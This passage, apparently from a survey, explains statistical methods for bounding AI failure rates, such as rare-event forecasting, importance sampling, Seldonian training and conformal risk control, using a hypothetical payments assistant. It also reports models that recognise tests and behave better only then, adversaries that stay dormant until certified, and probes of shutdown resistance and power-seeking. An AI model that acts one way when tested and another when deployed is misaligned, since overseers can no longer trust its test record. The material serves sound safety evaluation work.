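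Engineers have tried two ways around this. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Common faults show up early, and each remaining fault takes longer to find and contributes less to the failure rate.

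The other approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If the versions fail independently, the chance that several fail together is the product of their small failure rates. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli add that if two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely not reveal the shared failure.

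These calculations mostly concern systems that process several inputs a second. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that a tester can run quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard would take about 1.3 years. The payments assistant is also slow, since it might make a few payments a day, and its developer can run thousands of copies at once. Three million trials, enough for a limit of one in a million, could be affordable. But somebody also has to decide whether each payment was right, which at one minute per payment would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 people working for a year.

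### Independent trials

Testers often produce thousands of prompts by varying a few templates. If the assistant handles one forged gas bill correctly, it will probably handle 24 near-copies correctly, so the copies add little evidence. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 trials count as about 2,900 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean run rises from 3 to roughly 10 in 10,000. Kaur treats this as an approximation. Testers also can't estimate *ρ* from a clean run, because every outcome is the same, so they have to get it from somewhere else.

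*ShellBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday tasks, covers 53,100 runs across 59 combinations of model and supporting software, all on the same 100 tasks. The runs measure behaviour on those tasks precisely, but for a claim about everyday tasks in general, the number of tasks matters more than the number of runs.

Repeating a prompt helps a tester learn whether that prompt is safe, because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single response from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, matched the majority verdict over 20 responses only 92.5% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in about 5.5% of cases even with the model's randomness setting at zero. But a tester with a fixed number of trials can estimate the average failure rate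 over all requests better by drawing new requests than by repeating old ones.

A test must also count the same unit that the claim is about. Kaur's example is the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on four of 328 prompts. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The share of harmful responses is more relevant because users receive individual responses.

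### A correct judge of harm

The judge's false alarms make the upper limit on the failure rate higher than it needs to be, but the limit stays valid. Missed failures make the limit too low. If the judge catches 80% of unauthorised payments of every kind, the tester can correct the limit by dividing it by 0.8, which raises it from 3 to 3.75 in 10,000. This correction fails if the judge always misses one kind of failure, such as payments on forged invoices.

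*ShellBench* counts runs on tasks with no safety criteria as passing on safety, which lowers its measured failure rate. Other runs raise the rate: 711 failed every criterion of their task, which the paper treats as a sign that the agent left no files at all. A user would hardly call an agent dangerous for doing nothing, but the benchmark's 8,340 safety failures include failures from these runs. Of the 362 safety criteria, 170 had no failures except from these runs.

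### An unchanged model

A test covers only the version that the tester ran. Developers update models, instructions and connected tools, often because a test has revealed a problem. Littlewood and Strigini explain why developers who fix the fault can't safely remove the failed trial from the record and keep the other 9,999. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit on how much worse the new fault could be. They see no way to gain high confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

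A strict tester would restart the count of the assistant's trials after every update. A developer who releases a new version each month and wants the 1% guarantee would need about 298,000 fresh trials a month. To reuse earlier results, the developer would have to argue that the update did not change the relevant behaviour, which is hard to do for a neural network because retraining can shift millions of weights at once.

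### Tests drawn from real use

A test run with no failures bounds the failure rate only for the kinds of situation that the tester sampled. Suppose that one real request in 1,000 is of a kind the tests didn't include. The assistant might fail on all of these, so the upper bound on the overall failure rate rises from 3 to 13 in 10,000.

Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a similarity scale based on word use, the test prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real queries. This shows that the test sets don't represent ordinary use. Their designers intended them to resemble what attackers send, and they may do so, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

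Attackers cause a deeper problem than a poor sample, because they choose their inputs. If the assistant mishandles one email in a million, a random sample will probably miss it, but a fraudster who discovers that email can send it to every user. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, tested an AI agent on simulated banking tasks. Without an active adversary, the agent broke a security rule in none of 191 tasks, which on its own would support an upper limit of about 1.6% on the failure rate. With an active adversary, it broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks.

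### Systems that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a system's ability to tell that it is being tested, can undermine a test even when the test requests look like real ones. If the assistant behaves well whenever it detects a test, a clean test record is little evidence of how it will behave with real money.

Models can often tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. Shown one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Both the models and the people found tests of agents easier to spot than tests of chatbots, which makes it harder to test a payments assistant reliably.

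The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Igor Ivanov, a critic of current alignment tests, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test in over 80% of transcripts and almost never misbehaved, but that misbehaviour returned when the model no longer recognised the tests. Singh cites a 2026 paper by Amelie Knecht and colleagues, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*, as evidence that a model can remark on being tested without acting differently. The effect probably varies between models and tasks, so a tester would have to measure it for the assistant being tested.

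If the assistant recognises 80% of 10,000 test payments and is always careful with those, only the other 2,000 are evidence about its behaviour in use, so the limit on its failure rate is 15 in 10,000 instead of 3. This still assumes that the unrecognised tests are otherwise typical. If the assistant recognises every test, the tests set no limit. Testers may undercount the recognised tests if they count only those the assistant mentions recognising, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

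### Sampling at random, realistically and in use

Testers can avoid choosing the test requests themselves by drawing them at random from the assistant's past work. The resulting limit on the failure rate applies to the period covered by the records of that work, and they won't include a fraud invented afterwards.

Replaying real emails with a simulated bank also removes some of the clues that a model could use to recognise a test, but removing all of them is hard. When Ivanov edited out the features that models had used to recognise his tests, they recognised the tests for other reasons. Replays also work less well for agents, because an assistant may send a supplier a question that nobody asked at the time. The records then contain no reply, so the tester has to invent one.

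Checking payments during actual use avoids both problems. Suppose users make a million payments in a month, and an auditor picks 10,000 at random after the assistant has acted. The assistant cannot treat the audited payments differently, because nothing distinguishes them when it acts. If all 10,000 are correct, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most about 300 payments went wrong that month. The bank could even hold the selected payments until someone has checked them, so that users bear the cost only of failures outside the sample. But the auditor would have to read private correspondence to know what each user had authorised.

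An audit also covers only past behaviour. Singh proves that no finite test, even a randomised one, can rule out an adversary who stays inactive until the system has passed and then acts. Singh proposes continued monitoring with the power to shut the system down. In simulated deployments of 24 tasks each, a monitor of this kind cut the average number of violations from 12.0 to 3.8. Part of this drop came from ending the work early, as the agents completed only about half of their tasks. Violations per attempted task fell from 50% to about 31%. Such a monitor also reacts only after failures occur, so it offers little protection if the assistant's first bad payment empties the account.

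## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

A system that passes 10,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000, and a bank with millions of users may worry about far rarer failures. Counting failures won't reveal these, but a tester may be able to estimate how likely they are from the probabilities a language model computes. The model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. A tester who can see these probabilities may learn that a request that got a safe answer had a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful one.

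### Extrapolating from the worst test requests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a request produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A tester can measure it by sampling many responses to the same request. If the behaviour is one specific text, the tester can instead multiply the model's probabilities for its tokens, which takes much less computation. Much of the risk in large-scale use comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method forecasts how high these probabilities will be when users send many more requests than the tester did.

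It first converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme-value theory, which engineers also use to predict record floods, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest values in a distribution follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues argue that these scores follow the Gumbel pattern. If so, the share *S* of requests that score above *ψ* satisfies, for high scores,

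ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*,

where *a* is negative. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/*n* gives the score that one request in *n* exceeds:

*ψ*ₙ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.

Converting back gives the elicitation probability, *p*ₙ = exp(−exp(−*ψ*ₙ)). The logarithm of *p*ₙ shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

Suppose a tester sends the payments assistant 1,000 emails. The tenth-worst has a 10⁻⁸ chance of causing an unauthorised payment and the worst has a 10⁻⁶ chance, so the tester will almost certainly see no failure. From the tenth-worst to the worst, the exponent shrinks in magnitude from 8 to 6, a factor of three-quarters. If it shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in the number of emails, the worst of 10,000 will have about a one in 32,000 chance, and the worst of a million about one in 340.

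Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, which implies that the other 28% missed by a factor of thousands on average. About a third of all forecasts were too low, which is dangerous because it understates the risk.

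They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response over all the requests, which is the quantity *ε* limits in a guarantee. Their forecasts for up to 500,000 requests, based on 1,000 test requests, were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

The method did better on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. The tester varied the developer's standing instructions to the model. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 0.05, or 0.14 where no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above one half. A model's answers may not match what it does when it can act.

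This method gives an estimate without a confidence level. The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude more requests than the test. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend to billions of requests, but that would mean extrapolating six orders of magnitude from 1,000 requests, which nobody has checked. The forecast also assumes that real and test requests come from the same distribution. Even if they do, it can miss a failure with a separate cause. If one email in a million contains a phrase that reliably makes the assistant pay, the ten worst of 1,000 ordinary emails probably contain no trace of it.

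### Importance sampling

A tester who suspects which situations are dangerous can test them far more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of situation *x* in real use and *Q*(*x*) its probability in the test. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the assistant fails in that situation and 0 if it doesn't. After *n* tests drawn from *Q*, the estimated failure rate is

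(1/*n*) Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) × *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*Q*(*x*ᵢ).

A failure in a situation that the tester drew 1,000 times too often counts for only one-thousandth of a failure.

Suppose one email in a million is a forged final demand, and the assistant pays half of these. Its true failure rate is one in two million, so a tester who drew emails at random would need about two million to see one failure. Instead, the tester uses a test of 1,000 emails, half of which are forged demands. The assistant pays about 250 of these, and each of these failures has a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or two in a million. The estimate is 250 × 0.000002/1,000, or one in two million, which matches the true rate.

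The other 500 emails are ordinary, and if none of them produces a failure, that supports only an upper limit of about 0.6% on the rate of other kinds of failure. The test measures a known failure precisely but reveals almost nothing about unknown ones. Importance sampling therefore normally yields an estimate rather than an upper limit, and the estimate is correct on average if the weights are exact and every kind of failure has some chance of appearing in the test. A statistician can add a valid upper limit, but its tightness depends on the largest weights, which here belong to the ordinary emails.

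The formula also needs *P*(*x*), which nobody knows for real emails. The problem is easier when the request is fixed and only the model's wording varies, because the model supplies the exact probability of each response. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes how Rico Angell and colleagues used these probabilities in 2026. They altered a model's internal state to make it behave unsafely, sampled responses from the altered model, and reweighted them to estimate how often the original would respond harmfully. This took far fewer samples than testing the original directly.

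Wu and Hilton gave the problem its current form in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They tried to estimate how often a small model given random inputs would choose one particular token. They knew the true answers because they had run the models on about four billion inputs of each kind. Their importance-sampling methods searched for inputs that produced the token. They pointed out that this makes estimation at least as hard as finding a failure, because a search that finds nothing will probably give an estimate of zero.

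Wu and Hilton therefore also tried a method that needs no example of the failure. It records the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) just before it chooses a token. The method splits each record into a part relevant to the target token and a remainder, then pairs every relevant part with every remainder as if the two were independent. This way, *n* inputs give *n*² combinations, and some may produce the token even if none of the inputs did.

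Parulekar and Liu compared these methods on tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, in models of one, two and four layers. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The pairing method overestimated the probabilities, especially for those tokens.

Another method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one set of activations in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on through six thresholds, the event has a probability of one in a million. At each threshold the method discards the activations that fall short, copies the rest and perturbs the copies to get new ones. Its estimates were less biased than those of the pairing method but varied more. It did about as well or better when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally, and worse when underestimates were penalised much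 more heavily. Someone deciding whether to release a system should probably care more about underestimates, which favours the pairing method. But neither method gives a bound on the true probability, since both replace the network's real activations with a simplified distribution.

### Exploring the tree of possible responses

For a fixed prompt, a model's possible responses form a tree. Each branch adds one token, and each complete response is a path from the root to a tip. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model gives only one response at a time, so the probability of a harmful response is the sum of the probabilities of all the harmful paths. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of up to 128 tokens, there are about 10^640 paths, far too many to check individually.

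Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound by adding up the probabilities of the harmful paths in the small part of the tree they visit. The bound needs no confidence level, because the paths they miss could only increase the total. They assume that once a response becomes harmful, it stays harmful however it continues, so they can count a whole branch as soon as the oracle flags its beginning.

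To decide where to look, the search uses a comparison of the model's activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses. It favours branches that are probable and whose activations resemble the harmful examples. The tests used four prompts, with 1,000 generated tokens allowed for each. The values below are for the model's standard randomness setting, with sampling restricted to the 20 most probable tokens at each step. Ordinary sampling with the same token allowance produced no harmful response to any prompt, so the last column gives the Clopper–Pearson upper limit at 95% confidence.

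| Model | Prompt | Lower bound from the tree | Upper limit from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | A | 3 in 100 trillion | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | B | 4 in 10 million | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | C | 4 in 100 million | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | D | 2 in 100 million | 12% |

For prompt B, these results place the true probability between 4 in 10 million and 5%, a range of about five orders of magnitude. The lower bound would refute a claim that harmful answers to this prompt are rarer than one in 10 million. But no lower bound can show that a model is safe, because the unexplored part of the tree could contain a lot of harm. A longer search raises the bound towards the true value but doesn't show how far away that value is.

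For at least three of the prompts, the oracle was a short list of terms, so a response that mentioned one of them in a warning counted as harmful. The bounds for these prompts are sound for the event "the response contains a listed term", which is broader than giving dangerous help.

To show that a model is safe, a tester must also add up the probabilities of the harmless responses. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this with a program that computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a response meets a constraint. At each step, the program takes the most probable unresolved branch and extends it by one token, or checks it against the constraint if the response is complete. The lower bound is the total probability of the responses that passed, and the upper bound is one minus the total probability of those that failed. The gap between the bounds is the total probability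 of the branches still unresolved.

In a toy example, a user asks a model to list some files, and the constraint forbids commands that delete files or change permissions. After eight runs of the model, BEAVER has found acceptable commands with a total probability of 58% and forbidden ones with 9%, so the chance of an acceptable command is between 58% and 91%. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploration could resolve every branch above a given probability with fewer runs.

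BEAVER was tested on five models with between 4 billion and 70 billion weights, using prompts written to provoke leaked email addresses, insecure code or toxic text. A prompt counted as risky if the chance of an acceptable response was below 90%, and as safe otherwise. For toxic text from Google's Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER proved 281 of 300 prompts risky and one safe. Another verifier, which added up the probabilities of randomly sampled responses, proved only 52 risky. For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, BEAVER proved 54 prompts risky and 142 safe, and left 104 undecided. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt.

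A model can break the constraint one time in ten and still count as "safe" here, which is far too often for a payments assistant. Tightening the result takes much more computation. For toxic text from Qwen3-4B, lowering the cut-off for unresolved branches from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 took about seven times as many runs of the model but reduced the unresolved probability only from 22% to 18%. To put an upper bound of one in a million on harm, the program would have to resolve all but a millionth of the total probability. These responses were also at most 32 tokens long, and the tree grows quickly with length.

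Wadhwa and colleagues also compared BEAVER with their own implementation of the method by Nazeri and colleagues, giving both the same allowance on 50 prompts per task. BEAVER proved more prompts risky on both models and both tasks they tried. For toxic text from Gemma, it proved 47 prompts risky, while the other method proved 20. This comparison suits BEAVER, because proving a prompt risky requires finding harmful responses with a combined probability above 10%, and following the most probable branches is a good way to find them. It doesn't test which method is better at finding one harmful response in a billion, the task Nazeri and colleagues designed theirs for.

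A tester can extend these bounds beyond a single prompt by drawing prompts at random and counting how many are provably risky. Wadhwa and colleagues found with 95% confidence that, for each of the five models, at least 42% of their adversarial email prompts were risky. The result for each prompt is exact, and only the step from the sample to the full set of prompts is statistical. The payments assistant is harder to bound because its behaviour depends not only on its own wording but also on replies from suppliers and banks, which the model's token probabilities don't determine.

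### Estimating from the network's structure

Suppose the assistant makes a disastrous payment only when 20 internal conditions all hold, and each is true half the time. In a test of 1,000 emails, each condition would hold for about 500, but the 20 would almost certainly never all hold at once. Someone who understood the mechanism could multiply the probabilities and get one in 1,048,576 without seeing a failure. This calculation assumes that the conditions are independent. If they tend to occur together, the true probability could be thousands of times higher.

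The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants to make this kind of reasoning systematic. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) set out to define a "heuristic estimator", a procedure that treats quantities as independent until it is given an argument that they are related, and then revises its estimate. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes how this could apply to AI safety. One neural network would check another's outputs for a catastrophe. An estimator with a good enough explanation of how both networks work could then calculate how often the checking network would raise an alarm, even if it never did so in testing.

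ARC's main recent result concerns much simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and applies a simple function such as a ReLU. The weights are chosen at random, and the network isn't trained. The task is to calculate the network's average output over inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

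The method follows the whole distribution of inputs through the network, layer by layer, without running any individual input. It describes the distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages of the activations, and the second-order ones are their variances and the covariances between pairs. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The method can calculate exactly how multiplying by weights changes the cumulants. The ReLU is harder, so the method approximates its effect with a series of polynomials and drops the small terms. After the last layer, the first-order cumulants are the estimated average outputs. If the last step outputs 1 when a number exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, this average is the estimated probability of exceeding the threshold.

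Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and high enough accuracy, the best version of their method needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers networks with polynomial functions in place of ReLUs, but the experiments used ReLUs. In networks 256 units wide, with the same computation for both methods, sampling's mean squared error was about 1,000 times as large as their method's with two hidden layers, and roughly 10 to 100 times as large with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of their method did worse than sampling.

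The advantage was clearest for rare events. Sampling 5,695 inputs is worse than guessing zero once the true probability falls below one in 5,695. With about the same computation, the new method had a typical error under 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000. It beat sampling and three other methods down to probabilities of about one in 57 million.

These results are estimates, even though a theorem supports them. The theorem limits the average error over all random choices of weights, so an individual network's error could be much larger. This matters little for networks with random weights, but training selects weights for their effects and can coordinate them in ways that a presumption of independence ignores. A model that behaved well in tests and badly elsewhere would be an extreme case of such coordination.

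Wu and colleagues conjecture that a method based on a network's structure can match any other way of estimating the network's behaviour if it also has a record of how training selected the weights. The conjecture, which they call bold, comes from 2025 work by Eric Neyman and colleagues at ARC. So far the evidence for it comes from untrained networks whose inputs follow a known formula. ARC has not yet extended the method to trained MLPs, or to realistic inputs such as emails, which are available only as examples.

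## Enforcing a statistical limit in training and use

A developer can build a failure-rate test into training, so that the training procedure rarely returns a model that exceeds the limit. Testing only a finished assistant may reveal that its failure rate is too high, but won't lower it. Related methods restrict how freely the model acts in use, without changing the model itself.

### Training that can return no solution

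Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a class of training procedures that they called Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user chooses a measure of harm, *g*, scaled so that any value above zero is unacceptable, and a tolerance, *δ*. A procedure *a* that learns from data *D* must then satisfy

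Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − *δ*.

Over many random draws of data, the procedure returns an unacceptable model at most a fraction *δ* of the time. The user only has to recognise harm when it occurs, because the procedure estimates *g* from examples.

A typical Seldonian algorithm splits the data in two. It uses one part to train a candidate model that performs well and seems likely to pass a safety test. It uses the other part, which had no influence on the candidate, to compute an upper bound on the candidate's harm. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

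Suppose the developer of the payments assistant holds back 4,000 requests for the safety test and requires 95% confidence that the assistant makes at most one unauthorised payment per 1,000 requests. A candidate that makes no mistakes in the test passes, because the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.75 in 1,000. A single mistake raises the bound to about 1.2 in 1,000, so the candidate fails. Even a candidate with a true failure rate of one in 4,000, a quarter of the allowed rate, has only about a 37% chance of passing. Training therefore has to bring the failure rate well below the allowed rate.

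"No solution found" counts as safe by definition. In practice, the developer would keep the old model or make the assistant ask about every payment, so the guarantee is only useful if that fallback is acceptable.

In one of the 2019 experiments, Thomas and colleagues tried to improve the rule that sets how much insulin people with type 1 diabetes inject before meals, without making low blood sugar more common. They used a detailed simulator of human metabolism. An ordinary learning algorithm often produced rules that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial rule with one to five months of data.

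### Seldonian training for language models

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a "reward model" learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) turned this into a Seldonian algorithm called HC-RLHF. It uses one scoring model for helpfulness and another, the "cost model", for harm. The language model learns to be helpful while keeping its average harm score, plus a margin for uncertainty, below a threshold. It must then pass a safety test on prompts held back from training.

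In 30 runs on a model with 1.5 billion weights, with *δ* set at 10%, every candidate passed the safety test and none exceeded the threshold on a large separate dataset. Thirty independent runs without a failure would be just enough to show with 95% confidence that the procedure fails less than 10% of the time, but these runs resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. Because every candidate passed, the runs don't show whether the safety test would stop one that exceeds the threshold. Chittepu and colleagues then tested five thresholds once each on a model with 3 billion weights. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a safety test, missed the two strictest.

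HC-RLHF limits the average score from the cost model, which is a weak definition of harm because many harmless responses can offset a terrible one, just as 1,000 correctly paid bills could offset an emptied account. The cost model also learns only from comparisons, and adding the same number to every score would not change how well it fits them. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the scores of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down, which helps anchor the scale. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out of HC-RLHF, so a threshold of zero has no clear meaning.

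Their safety test also assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution. This is usually reasonable for a large sample but can fail badly for rare events. If all 4,000 test payments go right and each has a loss of zero, their formula (Student's t-test) gives an upper limit of exactly zero. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian". Hoeffding's inequality, an alternative that both papers mention, requires only that scores fall within a fixed range. For 4,000 clean payments it gives a limit of 1.9%, about 26 times the Clopper–Pearson limit.

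*Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, introduces a single proof framework for a broad family of these methods and makes their statistical assumptions explicit. It identifies a failure that can occur when learned evaluators or inferred feedback replace direct evidence of harm. These proxies can create dependence in data that the certificate treats as independent, so a system can appear certified while violating its safety constraint. The paper also derives conditions under which valid certification is still possible.

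For example, if the developer trains an automatic judge partly on the 4,000 test requests, the judge's mistakes on those requests won't be typical of its mistakes elsewhere. Fresh requests would fix this, but would not help if the assistant has learned to make payments that the judge wrongly approves. The developer would then need people to label at least a sample.

Imperfect risk scores can still support a guarantee if someone can bound their errors, which is the difficult part. *Safety Game* (2025) describes a cap on how much riskier a language model's answers may be, on average, than a safe fallback answer. If every risk score is within *ε* of the truth, lowering the cap by 2*ε* keeps the true risk within the original cap, because the scores of the answer and the fallback can each be wrong by up to *ε*.

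### Repeated attempts on the same safety data

A developer whose candidate fails will want to try again, but the confidence level assumes that the test data had no influence on the candidate. A developer who trains on the failed requests can fix those requests without improving the assistant elsewhere. In the extreme case, a model that has memorised all 4,000 answers will pass no matter how badly it handles new requests.

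Even if the developer never looks at the requests, testing many candidates on the same requests makes it more likely that a bad one passes, just as rerunning a failed test does. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that choosing the most ambitious candidate that still looks safe tends to select one whose risk was underestimated.

The usual correction divides *δ* among the attempts. It relies on the union bound, under which the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances, whether or not the events are independent. If the developer tests *k* candidates and allows each a *δ*/*k* chance of passing wrongly, the chance that any bad candidate passes is at most *δ*. With 20 candidates and 95% confidence overall, each test must use 99.75% confidence. A clean run of 4,000 requests then supports a limit of 1.5 in 1,000, compared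 with 0.75 in 1,000 for a single candidate. The number of clean trials needed for the same limit grows slowly with the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, each would need only about 3.3 times as many as a candidate tested alone.

A developer who doesn't know how many attempts to expect can allow *δ*/2 for the first, *δ*/4 for the second and so on, because the total never exceeds *δ*. The same reasoning covers several tests of one candidate. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026), which concerns AI-proposed revisions to formal specifications, splits an allowance between a test on all cases and a test on a core group, and its proof works even when the groups overlap.

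This correction still holds if the developer learns only that a candidate failed before moving on to the next, because that message is the same for every failure. It does not hold if the developer studies the individual mistakes, because each possible set of mistakes could lead to a different next candidate, and *k* would have to count all the candidates that might have followed. The simplest way to restore the confidence level is then to use a fresh set of test data.

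Chittepu and colleagues widen the safety margin during training for a related reason. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to the same prompts, so the model can look safer on them than it is. The wider margin makes the trained model more likely to pass the held-out test, but the guarantee comes from the test.

### Conformal risk control

Suppose the payments assistant gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 100. It pays automatically if the score is below a cut-off and otherwise asks the user. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, showed how to choose such a cut-off from *n* past cases, known as calibration data. Let *L*ᵢ(*λ*) be the loss in case *i* when the rule has a level of caution *λ*, and let *B* be the largest possible loss. The method picks the least cautious setting for which

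(*L*₁(*λ*) + … + *L*ₙ(*λ*) + *B*)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

The expected loss in the next case is then at most *α*.

Take 999 past payments and count a loss of 1 whenever the assistant would have made an unauthorised payment without asking. The developer wants an expected loss of at most 1%. With invented numbers:

| Cut-off | Questions to the user | Unauthorised payments made | (Payments made + 1)/1,000 |
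|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 21 | 2.2% |
| 50 | 90 | 14 | 1.5% |
| 40 | 160 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 30 | 310 | 4 | 0.5% |

Of these cut-offs, 40 is the least cautious that qualifies. The extra 1 treats the next payment as if it will go wrong. With a cut-off of 40, at most ten of the 1,000 payments, including the next one, can be unauthorised and go through. If the next payment is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, its chance of being one of those ten is at most 1%. (The full proof also handles the fact that the cut-off depends on which payment comes last.)

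The loss can also be an amount of money. If payments cannot exceed £200 and the limit is an average loss of £1 per payment, the losses over the 999 past payments may total up to £800. Very low limits require as much data here as in ordinary testing. To keep the expected failure rate to one in a million, the developer needs at least 999,999 calibration payments, even if none goes wrong.

The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as having the same joint distribution in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though the cards are not independent. Payments stop being exchangeable if fraudsters change their methods after the developer sets the cut-off. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to such data. The developer must also avoid training the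 risk score on the calibration payments, because *ReCIRC* (2026) notes that the proof assumes the training data are independent of the calibration data.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the guarantee is an average over the calibration data as well as the next case. An unlucky calibration sample can therefore produce a cut-off that lets through more than 1% of payments for as long as the assistant uses it. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, aiming to miss at most 10% of each polyp's pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so the rate must have exceeded 10% in many splits. A Seldonian test with *δ* at 5% would limit how often this happens, but would require a larger safety margin.

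Conformal risk control also requires that more caution never increases the loss. Asking about more payments could break this condition, because a user who gets 30 questions a day may start approving payments without reading the questions. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to *B*. They restore the guarantee by replacing each loss with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this can make the rule far too cautious. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this remedy with a similar correction to the average loss, which is less cautious but is guaranteed only in the limit of large samples.

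*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead bases a guarantee on stability, which roughly means that no single case has much influence on the chosen setting. Prinster and colleagues use a related condition to limit the share of false claims in a model's answers to medical questions. Deleting doubtful claims from an answer can increase that share if some of them were true.

### Agents that take many steps

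An agent may use several unreliable tools before it does anything harmful. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, combine limits on the probability of each failure into an upper bound on the chance that an action breaks a security policy. A monitor intercepts each action, computes the bound and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

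In the main example, an employee asks an agent to remove confidential material from one file, merge the result with a second file and email it to an outside supplier. The first file has a 90% chance of containing confidential material and the second has a 20% chance. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time. The email leaks confidential material if the second file contains any, or if the first file does and redaction fails.

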